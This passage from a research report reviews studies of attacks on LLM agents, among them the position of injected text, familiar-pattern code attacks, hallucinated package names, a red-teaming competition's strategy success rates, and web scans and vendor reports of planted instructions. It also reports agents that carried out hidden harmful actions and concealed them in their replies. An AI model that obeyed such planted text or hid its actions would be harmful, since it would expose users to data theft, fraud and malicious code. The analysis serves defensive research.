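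The success rates exclude runs in which the agent's output was invalid, for example because it called a tool that did not exist. On average, 71.8% of outputs were valid with the malicious instruction alone, and 90.1% were valid with a harmless request for an available tool. This difference does not explain the increase in success, because counting every invalid output as a failure widens the gap, giving mean success rates of about 27% and 69%.

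The evidence for the comparison with human psychology is weaker. If carrying out a small request makes an agent more compliant, the attack should need the harmless action to come first. But the order of the two actions changed the success rate by only 4.0 points on average. Putting the harmless request before the malicious one in the text made a larger difference, raising success by 13.2 points, though most of that came from GPT-4o-mini. The attack therefore seems to depend more on what the agent reads than on what it has already done.

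Nakash and colleagues also tested the attack with a sentence about the agent's plan inserted into the agent's own reasoning. The attack succeeded 81.8% of the time with no inserted sentence, 93.0% with a sentence about only the harmless request, and 97.1% with a stated intention to carry out both the harmless and the malicious request. An attacker who controls only a web page cannot normally write in this part of the input, so these figures do not describe a realistic attack, but they suggest that an agent rarely reconsiders an intention once it appears in its reasoning. In some runs, the agent expressed doubts about the malicious request in its reasoning but carried it out anyway.

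### Content that arrives too late

Planted text can influence an agent only if the agent reads it, so early text has an advantage regardless of how the agent would judge it. In Rashidi's study of GPT-4o-mini, described earlier, this was the main reason attack success fell from 60% when the text was in the first tool result to 10% when it was in the third. Success was 0% for the fourth and fifth results. Every task needed only three tools, so the agent reached the planted text in 4 of 20 runs when it was in the fourth result and 1 of 20 when it was in the fifth, and it did not follow the text in any of those runs.

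The success rate at each position is the chance that the agent reaches the text multiplied by the chance that it follows the text once it has read it:

- first result: 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60
- second result: 0.35 × 0.57 = 0.20
- third result: 0.35 × 0.29 = 0.10

Agents reached the instruction as often in the third result as in the second, but followed it half as often. Rashidi suggests that ordinary results from earlier tools establish what the task is about, which makes a stray instruction easier to ignore.

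That explanation fits Zang and colleagues' finding that later content has less influence, but the evidence here is weak. Only seven runs reached the text when it was in the second result, and seven when it was in the third. Fisher's exact test for the difference in success between the first result (12 of 18) and the third (2 of 7) gives p ≈ 0.18. One of the two successes at the third result happened because the agent called the third tool first. Rashidi points out that tasks long enough to reach a third result may differ in other ways.

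*ToolHazard* (2026) also found that injections succeeded more often when the agent encountered them earlier. Again, the lower rate at later points may be because some agents finished before reaching them. In Zang and colleagues' test, where the researchers inserted the content themselves after a set round, success fell only from 43.5% to 29.9% in later rounds. Much of early text's advantage in ordinary use may therefore come from the agent being more likely to read it.

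Honest corrections also work better early. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), researchers withheld part of an agent's instructions and supplied it later. On one benchmark, agents scored 0.78 when a missing detail about the goal arrived a tenth of the way through the run, and 0.40 when it never arrived. Supplying missing constraints earlier made little difference. An agent that learns its goal late has already done the wrong work for much of the run, which can explain this pattern without any bias in its judgement.

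### Anchoring or consistency with retained text

Zang and colleagues came closest to testing for anchoring in the strict sense when they supplied all the evidence against the attacker's conclusion. The attacks still succeeded in 18.3% of cases. Without an attack, GPT-5.1 reached the same conclusions in 6–11% of cases, depending on the feedback design, but in those runs it had to find the evidence itself.

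The agent probably sometimes gave too little weight to evidence it already had. But the 43.5% success rate fell by more than half once the agent had the evidence, so poor searching was a larger problem than underweighting evidence. The two problems may be connected, since an agent that already leans toward approving a loan may not look for reasons to refuse it. Some of the attacks also used explicit commands, and continuing to obey a command is different from anchoring on a piece of evidence.

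Retained text explains more of the results. Neutralising the history lowered the attack success rate by 16 points, just under half of the attacks' increase over the rate without an attack. The attacker's document stayed in the input throughout and could account for much of the rest.

A model may also give special weight to text presented as its own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then gave it advice, or none, and let it answer again. It changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the researchers said that the visible answer came from another model, showing it made no significant difference. They attribute the effect to a drive for self-consistency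 "rather than mere anchoring".

The same model overreacted to contrary evidence. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as the advice's stated accuracy justified. When the answer was visible, the ratio was still about 2.0, after adjusting for the extra confidence the model gained from seeing it. This fits the sharp fall in attack success when Zang and colleagues supplied all the counter-evidence, but the model was answering two-choice questions about latitude, which are much simpler than plans.

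Authorship cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested read wrong solutions written by other models, and their accuracy still fell. In a number puzzle, their new solutions were also closer in structure to the wrong solution than those written without seeing it. A visible answer to a short question gives a model little to copy, whereas a full solution or plan contains steps it can reuse.

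An agent can also appear committed to a plan because its runs read the same evidence. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, ran Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 questions. When the model's internal activity at the fourth step was similar across runs, the runs also tended to vary less in length. But the similarity of the retrieved texts predicted this better, and controlling for it removed the association. Internal activity also looked much the same whether the agent was reliably right or reliably wrong, so an agent that has settled on a plan has not necessarily been misled.

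Agents can also fail to correct an error when the evidence against it is in their input. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by groups of agents and found that errors usually entered early. In most of the runs, the record already contained evidence that would have stopped the failure, but no agent used it. The study covered only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents do use such evidence to correct themselves.

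On balance, "anchoring" describes the timing fairly well but explains it poorly. Content has gradually less influence the later it arrives, and early content loses influence when someone edits the history. Both patterns are what we would expect if the agent were staying consistent with the text that remains in its context. It is less certain whether the agent's own plan carries extra weight. Repeating Zang and colleagues' test with the plan attributed to another agent would help to settle this.

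The explanation matters for defence because the software around the model can remove or rewrite old plans between rounds. Warning the model about them may help less, since the models in Cheng and colleagues' study kept making similar mistakes even after the prompt told them the earlier solution was wrong.

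## Familiar patterns that make models overlook what differs

An agent can also misread material that contains no slanted description or misleading early claim. When code looks like a well-known routine, a model may report what such routines usually do and miss the detail that differs. The studies of ordinary questions described earlier did not directly test this pull toward common cases.

Models also fall back on familiar patterns when they lack a fact. If they need software they have no record of, they often make up a plausible name that no real software has. An attacker who predicts that name can register it and wait for a model or user to install the attacker's software.

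### A small change in a well-known routine

Programmers often write the same short routines, for example to sort a list or find a prime number, so models see many copies of them in training. Bernstein, Beste and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know This Function*, tested whether models still read such a routine closely after someone has changed one detail. They call the failure to do so abstraction bias, and deliberately exploiting it a familiar pattern attack.

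The test used 50 short Python programs that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash could usually follow. The researchers inserted ten altered routines into each program, one at a time, so that the routine's result decided what the program did next. Each model predicted the output of each of the 500 resulting programs ten times, without running them, and the researchers compared these predictions with the real output.

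| Model | Accuracy, original program | Accuracy, routine added unaltered | Accuracy, routine added with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 93.5% | 8.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.3% | 77.2% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.2% | 88.2% | 24.1% |

The middle column is the control. Adding the routine in its usual form made the programs longer and more complicated but barely changed accuracy. The sharp drop in the last column therefore comes from the small change, not the extra code.

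The errors also went in a consistent direction. The routine's result determined which of two paths the program took, so guessing would have been right about half the time. The models were right only 9–24% of the time, which means they usually chose the path that the unaltered routine would have led to.

The control does not show that these models could have followed the steps, because a model can also predict the result of an unaltered routine by recalling what such routines do. Testing the models on unfamiliar routines of equal difficulty would show whether familiarity causes the error or the models are simply poor at tracing this kind of code. This matters to defenders because better tracing would fix the second problem but not necessarily the first.

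### Names, structure and selection

A model might misjudge a function because of its name, for example by assuming that a function with "sort" in its name sorts. Bernstein and colleagues tested this by replacing every name in the routines with random characters. Accuracy on the altered routines rose only from 11.7% to 18.9%, while accuracy on the unaltered ones fell from 95.2% to 87.6%. (Bernstein and colleagues label the first pair of figures the attack's success rate, but they fit the paper's other results only as the models' accuracy.) The gap between altered and unaltered routines shrank from 83.5 points to 68.7, so names explain at most a small part of the effect. The models apparently recognised the routines mainly by their structure.

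However, GPT-4o helped to generate the ten changes, and the researchers kept only those that misled it, so they are not typical of small changes. In a wider search, 1,000 attempts produced 81 effective changes in one setting and 88 in another. Most attempts failed, either because the model noticed the change or for other reasons. But new effective changes kept appearing throughout the search, which suggests that a defender could not list them all.

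Because of this selection, the results for Claude and Gemini are better evidence of a general weakness than those for GPT-4o. Neither model was used to choose the changes, yet both usually missed them. The effect also persisted when the routines were translated into other programming languages. Averaged over the three models, accuracy on altered routines was 16.7% in Python, 24.6% in C, 19.3% in Rust and 21.8% in Go, compared with 79–86% on unaltered ones.

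### From wrong predictions to other tasks

Predicting a program's output is an artificial task, so the researchers tried two others. In one, the models summarised web pages from their source code, and some pages contained text that a browser would never display. The models correctly left that text out 65.5% of the time when the page contained an unaltered routine, but only 12.0% of the time when the routine was altered.

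In the other task, the models had to rewrite programs in a different style without changing what the programs did. The share of rewrites that still worked fell from 84.3% to 49.7%. GPT-4o did much better at this than at prediction, preserving the program's behaviour in 72% of rewrites that contained an altered routine. It may often have copied the changed line correctly without working out what the line did.

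In an exploratory test, three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) got most of the altered routines right. But one routine cut their average accuracy from 100% to 13%, and Claude Opus 4.1 got it wrong every time. The same kind of change did not fool the models in the other routines the researchers tried, so the weakness seems specific to that routine. The researchers did not test reasoning models systematically, so the models' overall failure rate is unknown.

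Newer models still make mistakes when they analyse code. *Beyond True or False* (2026) found that correct explanations of security flaws often relied on surface features of the code. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), every model tested, including Claude Sonnet 5, failed to reconcile its reasoning with its final verdict 50–69% of the time. Neither study involved an attacker or isolated the effect of familiarity, so they are only weak evidence of how newer models would handle a familiar pattern attack.

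These results show only that models misjudge code. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use the method to get a dangerous change past an automated reviewer, but they did not test that, and no agent in their study approved, installed or ran anything. They also assumed that the model would only read the code. A coding agent with a terminal could run the program and see the real output, although running untrusted code is itself risky.

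### Packages that do not exist

Most software relies on packages, ready-made code that developers download from public registries. The largest registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, and anyone can publish a package there under an unused name. When a model writes code, it sometimes refers to a package that does not exist. Installing it normally fails, but if an attacker has registered the name, the installation delivers the attacker's code, which can run before anyone has looked at it.

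This attack needs no injected text, so a filter on incoming text cannot detect it. The attacker only has to know which name the model is likely to produce. Park's *Slopsquatting* credits Seth Larson with naming the attack, a play on "typosquatting", in which attackers register names that people are likely to type by mistake.

Attackers can also use indirect prompt injection, choosing a package name and planting it in the files that guide a coding agent, as in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) and *Trust Me, Import This* (2026). *Importing Phantoms* (2025) similarly distinguishes "natural" inventions, which a model produces unprompted, from "induced" ones, where the request already contains the false name.

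Invented package names are only loosely related to models' tendency to favour common cases. A model that misses a change in a familiar routine overlooks correct information it was given, whereas a model that invents a package lacks the information and makes up a name that follows familiar naming habits. Park found that models often joined fragments of real names or borrowed a name from another programming language.

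### How often the same name returns

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, made the first large measurement of how often models refer to software packages that don't exist. They generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code with 16 models and collected 2.23 million package references. Of these, 19.7% were to nonexistent packages, under 205,474 different names. The average rate was 5.2% for OpenAI's commercial models and 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

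An invented name is useful to an attacker only if it comes up again. To test this, the researchers took 500 requests that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. The results split sharply:

- 43% of the names came back all ten times.
- 39% never came back.
- 58%, including those that came back every time, returned more than once.

Only about 3% of the invented names returned exactly once. Some are random slips, but the rest recur often enough for an attacker to find them by asking the same question a few times. Restricting the models to their more probable words slightly increased the rate of invented names. In many cases, the invented name seems to be the model's most probable answer.

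Most of the names were too different from real ones for a spelling check to catch. Among the invented Python names, only 13.4% were within two characters of a real package's name, and 48.6% differed from the nearest one by six characters or more. 81% of the names were each invented by only one of the 16 models, so an attacker would usually need to know which model the victim was using.

### Repeats on newer models

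Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package references, about the same as the commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, was no worse than the others. The comparison with 2024 is rough, because Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models to list the packages they needed, while Churilov took names only from the code and install commands. The questions had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them.

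Small open models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight of them invented an average of 24.7% of their Python package names.

Churilov also found 104 names that all five models invented. These names made up less than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names but 42% of all invented references (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models at once, although the registries' rules block some of the 104.

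Attackers do not seem to be rushing to register these names. Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 names (1.1%) had been registered. One of these packages contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers who wanted to keep attackers from using the names. His list of shared names was accidentally public for most of that period, but those names were no more likely to be registered than the rest. With so few registrations, the study could have missed a small or moderate effect of the list being public.

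The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had belonged to malicious packages that the registries had since taken down.

### Do agents install them?

These measurements come from models that only wrote code. Agents can search the web or test their work, so they have a chance to notice that a package does not exist. Park gave 100 web-development tasks to 11 models, then gave the ten tasks that produced the most invented package names to three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor. The agents invented roughly half as many names as the models did. Cursor, which Park had connected to live documentation and web search, invented even fewer, though still some. Some of the improvement may be due to chance, because tasks chosen for unusually bad results tend to look better on a second attempt.

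Evidence that anyone installs the invented packages comes mainly from researchers who registered harmless packages under those names. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that the researcher Bar Lanyado published a package under a recurring invented name, and that it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Aikido, a security company, reports that Alibaba had copied the package's install command into its public instructions. The downloads show that an invented name can spread widely, but they don't show how many came from agents.

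A later case involved agents more directly. In January 2026, Eriksen registered an npm package name that appeared in 237 public code repositories even though no such package had ever existed (*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*). He traced the name to a batch of model-written skill files, which tell agents how to do particular jobs and which other developers had copied without checking. After an initial burst from automated scanners, the empty package had one to four downloads a day, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the files. That is plausible, but he reports only five days of these downloads and cannot see who made them.

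In that case, the agents did read the name in a file, but no attacker had put it there. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) found that coding agents install the packages listed in a project's setup instructions without questioning their names, sources or versions. A model's mistake can therefore persist in documents and affect agents that would not have made it themselves.

None of these studies shows an agent inventing a package name, installing an attacker's package under that name and causing damage as a result, though there is some evidence for each step separately.

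### A complete attack on coding agents

The closest demonstration used software repositories instead of packages. A user may ask an agent to download a project by name without saying whose account it is in, so the agent has to supply the account. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked six models for the addresses of ten popular projects from 2025 and five from before 2019. The models gave the wrong account 92.4% of the time for the recent projects and 0.9% of the time for the old ones, probably because only the old ones were in their training data. In 27% of the answers about recent projects, the account did not exist, so anyone could have registered it.

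The researchers then registered one such account and put a repository there containing instructions to run a harmless stand-in for malicious code. In a similar test, they asked general-purpose assistants to install a skill. The table shows some of the results.

| Agent and model | Fetched the researchers' files | Ran the code after fetching | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 20% |
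| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 20 | 5 of 7 | 25% |
| Copilot Chat, GPT-4.1 | 7 of 20 | 7 of 7 | 35% |
| Windsurf, SWE-1.5 | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 Codex | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% |

This is a demonstrated harmful action, because the agents ran an outsider's code on the user's machine. Only the first step relied purely on a predictable error. Downloading a repository does not normally run its code, so the second step needed planted instructions, which makes it an indirect prompt injection. A malicious package whose code runs during installation would not need that step. The success rates also depend on the target, since all the coding assistants were tested on a single recent project whose address models often got wrong.

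### Looking a name up first

Agents were far more likely to get the address right when they searched the web before downloading. In tests of one agent, Cursor CLI, the address was right in 877 of 939 runs with a search (93.4%) and in 4 of 442 without one (0.9%). The agent chose whether to search, so the two groups of runs may differ in other ways, but models with no search tool were almost as inaccurate as in the runs without a search.

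The user's wording affected whether models searched, but in opposite ways for different models. When told to download one project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never searched and Gemini 3 Flash searched in 95% of runs. When asked to print the download command instead, Claude searched in 80% of runs and Gemini in 10%. Developers therefore cannot rely on any one phrasing to make an agent search, but the software around the model could require a search every time.

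A search helps because it can find the right project. Checking only that a name exists is much weaker because, as Spracklen and colleagues point out, an invented name passes once an attacker registers a malicious package under it. They consider a list of known good packages more effective, though someone has to keep it up to date.

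## Attacks seen in public competitions and on the open web

Researchers designed almost all the attacks described so far, usually to isolate one cue. Other attackers use whatever they expect to work, so their texts are evidence of how often attacks rely on errors of judgement rather than simply giving orders. Most of the published examples are plain commands. But the largest searches were for stock phrases used in commands, so they would have missed pages that only slant the evidence. No report confirms that a planted text made a deployed agent harm a real user.

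The examples fall roughly into three types. Some are plain commands, often with a claim of authority. Others disguise the harmful action as a step in the agent's task, as Rahman and Kim's reworded pages did. The third type gives no order but uses slanted claims meant to change what the agent believes, as in an attack by content.

### A competition with 464 participants

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues report on a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it, with advice from AI developers and from government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. Participants made 271,588 distinct attempts to attack 13 models working as assistants with tools, coding agents or agents that operate a computer screen.

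In each simulated scenario, the participant wrote one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or a code comment. The text had to make the agent take a specified harmful action, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, the agent's reply also had to hide the action, because users often see only the reply.

Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The rate was 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.8% for Kimi K2, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks succeeded more often against agents with tools (4.8%) than against those operating a screen (3.1%) or writing code (2.5%).

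These rates understate how often the agents did the harmful thing, because most successes also required a clean reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and gave a clean reply in about 53% of those cases (0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 0.085). Claude Opus 4.5 gave a clean reply in 24% of such cases, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts.

Attacks succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. If Opus had been equally vulnerable in every scenario, and participants had spread their roughly 12,000 attempts evenly, at least one attack would have succeeded in about 30 scenarios. Opus therefore seems to be more vulnerable in some scenarios than in others, although participants may also have made more attempts in the scenarios where they were succeeding.

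The conditions favoured the attackers, who saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. The organisers also asked for some vendors' extra filters to be switched off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn. The leading models have since been replaced, and there are signs that newer ones are harder to attack. When the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

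### Which strategies worked

Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies. Each attempt used four on average. The table shows ten of the strategies.

| Strategy | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the agent's own reasoning | 13,878 | 4.3% |
| Forging boundaries between parts of the input | 56,603 | 4.0% |
| Giving a legitimate-sounding reason | 138,511 | 3.5% |
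| Claiming that other people approve | 15,137 | 3.5% |
| Openly ordering the agent to drop its rules | 50,086 | 3.4% |
| Impersonating the user or an authority | 111,270 | 3.4% |
| Claiming urgency | 64,244 | 3.3% |
| Presenting the action as necessary for the user's goal | 41,416 | 3.1% |
| Redefining dangerous terms as harmless | 34,273 | 1.9% |
| Appealing to emotion | 1,152 | 1.6% |

The two strategies at the top of the table make planted text look as if it came from the agent or the surrounding software. Ye and colleagues' explanation, that models judge the source of a text partly by how it reads, fits these strategies better than framing or anchoring does.

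But the differences are small, and 24 of the 27 strategies averaged between 3.0% and 4.3%. Disguised task steps did no better than open orders to drop the rules, whereas in Rahman and Kim's tests they did far better on most models. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because one competition text could use both strategies and each average includes every poorly written attempt. Most of the pages Rahman and Kim wrote by hand also failed.

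An approach with a low average success rate can also include a few very effective texts. Framing the situation as a simulation or a game worked in only 3.7% of attempts, but one participant wrote 63 nearly identical texts on this theme that together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios, counting four from a pilot round, and on nine models.

Attacks that had beaten a strong model were the most likely to work on other models. The researchers reran 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, and these worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the rerun attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Many attacks also failed when the researchers reran them on the model they had originally beaten.

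The competition could not test every reasoning tendency. Participants' text always came at the end of an existing conversation, so they could not bias the agent's first plan. Scoring also depended mostly on whether the agent took a specified action, so participants had little reason to try to change its opinions.

### Scans of the open web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from a public web archive for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They added results from two services that scan internet servers, reviewed the matches, and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. In the archive, the injections appeared on 285 of 24.8 million sites, or about one in 87,000.

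Few of these attacks looked like serious crimes. More than half (8,469) were meant to make an AI system produce rubbish, such as strings of random numbers. Thousands came from site owners who wanted to protect personal information or copyright, or to detect automated visitors. Another 1,521 promoted a product, site or person, and only 13 were attempts to extract secrets.

The researchers then gave 13 models pages containing 100 of the injections and asked for summaries. The models followed the planted text in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for commercial models whose weights are not public. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection but still followed it. The successful injections altered summaries, so the results do not show how often an agent would take a harmful action.

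Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections were attempts to replace the model's task outright. This figure follows largely from their search method, so it is not strong evidence that real attackers prefer commands. A page that contains a stock phrase for cancelling earlier instructions was nearly always written to cancel them. The search would have missed Schlichtkrull's airline with the doubtful refund offer, which used no such phrase. The researchers describe their count as a lower bound for explicit injections.

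Google scanned the same archive for similar phrases and reported in April 2026 that it found mostly pranks, promotion, notes for AI summarisers and attempts to keep AI agents away. It saw a few attempts to steal data or delete files, but considered them unsophisticated. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase may be from a very small base.

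Google found planted text on public web pages, but no agents that had obeyed it. Some coverage went much further than this evidence. AI News (2026), for example, said that public web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents".

### Cases from security companies

In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, catalogued 22 techniques for hiding and wording injections. Its most elaborate example was a page selling military-style glasses at a fake discount, which contained 24 injections aimed at AI systems that screen advertisements. Some of the text posed as new instructions, and some said that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement. The second message is a slanted claim, much like the forged earlier verdicts that Shahriar and colleagues showed to code reviewers. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled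 a working ad checker.

Unit 42 described 12 other cases. Judging by the published descriptions, eight are plain commands, including orders to delete a database, buy running shoes and send someone $5,000. Three are closer to disguised task steps, such as a subscription offer with instructions for signing the user up. The last is a slanted claim, in the footer of a site impersonating a betting company, that the site is the only official one. Unit 42 does not report that an agent acted on any of them.

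It labels 85.2% of the wording techniques "social engineering", but it uses that label so broadly that the figure does not establish that persuasion dominates. One example is an order to print the word "cabbage" five million times, which does not rely on an error of judgement. Khodayari and colleagues would count the same text as a task override, so the two figures, 85% and 99%, largely describe the same kind of text.

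The security company Forcepoint published ten more cases, which Hackread's *Hackers Use Hidden Website Instructions in New Attacks on AI Assistants* dates to April 2026. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, writes that the company found them by looking for four stock phrases, so it is unsurprising that nearly all are plain commands. They include requests for a secret key, a donation and the deletion of files. One page supports its command with a false claim that the copyright owner has forbidden AI systems to answer questions about the page.

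Several of the ten look more like jokes or experiments than crimes. One asks for a poem about corn, and another tells the AI to keep mentioning cows. Sewani concludes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but names no agent that carried out such an action. The instruction to send $5,000 is on a site that Unit 42 had also listed, so adding up the companies' cases would count some attacks twice.

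### Two campaigns tested on 26 models

The best evidence of deliberate fraud comes from Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026). In the first of two campaigns, an attacker set up a site that looked like documentation for a Python package. Hidden text told agents they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, and the visible page offered people the same purchase. This is a disguised task step, because a developer's agent may well need a key to finish its work.

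Zscaler gave a test agent a payment tool with no spending limit and ran it with 26 models. The agent paid with four of them: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two Llama models. No real money moved in the test. The attacker's cryptocurrency account had received real payments, but these were larger than the amount requested on the site, so they may have come from earlier frauds. There is no evidence that a customer's agent paid.

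The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text combined a stock command to ignore earlier instructions with false claims that the site was the official one. Here Zscaler asked the models which sites they trusted, and the answer depended on what else they had read:

- With the real DeBank site for comparison, no model trusted the fake.
- With other web pages but not the real site, GPT-5.4 trusted it.
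- With only the fake site, Claude Sonnet 4.5 trusted it.

This fits Zang and colleagues' finding that attacks on an agent's plan succeeded much less often when the agent had all the evidence against them. The error also involves misjudging what to trust rather than simple obedience, although the hidden command may have contributed. Zscaler calls the results "measurable real-world impact", but they come from its own test agent, and it does not say how many times it ran each model.

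### Job applications and promotion

Some job applicants have reportedly hidden prompts in their résumés to influence screening software. Srivastava (2026), in *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions*, relayed reports of the practice from Business Insider in September. SocialTalent's *Resume Screening Was Never Built to Be a Trust Boundary* describes a case in which the head of a company found about 1,500 characters of white text on a white background in an application for a legal and compliance job. The text was a plain command to rate the applicant as highly qualified.

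That example may be unusual. A large scan of real résumés found hidden injections in about 1% of them, and more than 90% of the injected texts gave no explicit instruction. This is the clearest sign that slanted claims may be common where people stand to gain from a favourable judgement. The search method also matters, because a search for stock commands would have missed most of these texts.

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack as subtle self-promotion that adds no qualifications, which covers such texts. Applicants have always promoted themselves this way openly. Hiding the text makes the attempt to deceive more obvious, but even then the applicant may be innocent. According to Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, some people may have used templates without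 knowing that they contained hidden text.

It is unclear whether hidden text changes who gets hired. The researchers whose work Duke describes chose not to test this. Some recruiters doubt it, and one told SocialTalent that recruiters often review applications in batches and stop once they have enough good ones. An applicant who loses a place to someone who used hidden text would have no way to find out.

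Businesses can promote themselves to AI systems in the same ways. Among the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, 1,040 promoted content or products, 542 demanded that the AI cite a particular source, and 502 demanded positive reviews. A page could belong to more than one group. These injections are commands, but 275 of the demands for positive reviews also used claims of authority or similar pressure.

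A business could achieve the same result without any command by planting favourable articles for AI systems to find. None of the web scans or company reports documents a case, but their methods were unlikely to catch one. A phrase search can't show whether an article calling a hotel the best in town was written by a guest or the owner.

### A false premise for AI browsers

In June 2026, the browser-security company LayerX published a demonstration of an attack that relied on a false premise. Its researchers built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, and asked AI browsers to solve it. An agent that answered a simple sum correctly learned that the game required a different number. The last step was to copy text from another page, which was in the user's code repository and contained login details. LayerX named the attack BioShocking, after a video game whose hero is brainwashed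 into following orders.

LayerX tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, and all six copied the details. The researchers had prepared the file containing the details, so nobody lost anything. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed the report, and the other three companies did not reply.

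This is better evidence about real products than Zscaler's tests on its own agent. But LayerX does not say how many times it ran the attack, and it did not test a page with the same copying request but no game. The false premise may have weakened the agents' caution, as LayerX believes. Or the agents may have copied the text because it was the next step in their user's task, in which case the wrong sums were unnecessary. The competition's simulation texts make LayerX's explanation more plausible, but they also posed as instructions from a control system, so they do not isolate the effect of the false premise either.

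### Sorting the cases

The rough test from the start of this report is whether a text would still work on an agent that ignored every command in what it reads. The answer is clear for an order to delete a database, which would fail, and for a false boast about a product, which could succeed. Many real texts contain both commands and claims, and nobody has tested which part influences the agent. The table therefore gives the closest type for each case.

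| Case | Closest type | Known to have acted on it | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injections found by Khodayari and colleagues | Plain command | Models writing summaries in a test | None |
| Unit 42's advertisement | Plain command with slanted claim | Nobody | None |
| Unit 42's 12 other cases | Eight plain commands, three disguised steps, one slanted claim | Nobody | None |
| Forcepoint's ten cases, from Sewani | Plain command | Nobody | None |
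| Zscaler's licence key | Disguised task step | 4 of 26 models in a test | Unclear; earlier payments to the account |
| Zscaler's DeBank imitation | Slanted claim with plain command | 2 of 26 models in a test | None |
| Hidden text in résumés | Mostly slanted claim | Unknown | Unknown |
| LayerX's puzzle | Disguised task step with false premise | Six products in a test | None |

Other readers might label some of these attacks differently. The running-shoe page in Unit 42's list tells the agent that it must buy the shoes to avoid failing a test. It counts here as a plain command because it also claims to override the agent's instructions, but it could be called a disguised step. The copyright claim in Forcepoint's list could count as a slanted claim. Even with these changes, the websites would still contain mainly explicit orders, and the résumés mainly claims.

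### What the evidence can miss

Each method of collecting attacks captures some kinds better than others. The competition shows what motivated people can do with good information, but the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so its mix of strategies reflects the habits of a small group. Web archives leave out most social media and private messages. A site can also show its planted text only to particular AI agents, in which case an ordinary archive would store a harmless page.

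The reports from Unit 42, Forcepoint, Zscaler and LayerX come from companies that sell protection against these attacks. These companies have good access to malicious pages, and their reports that a page existed can usually be trusted. But they choose which cases to publish, and a striking attempt at theft brings more publicity than many dull pages, so the published cases are poor evidence of how common each type of attack is.

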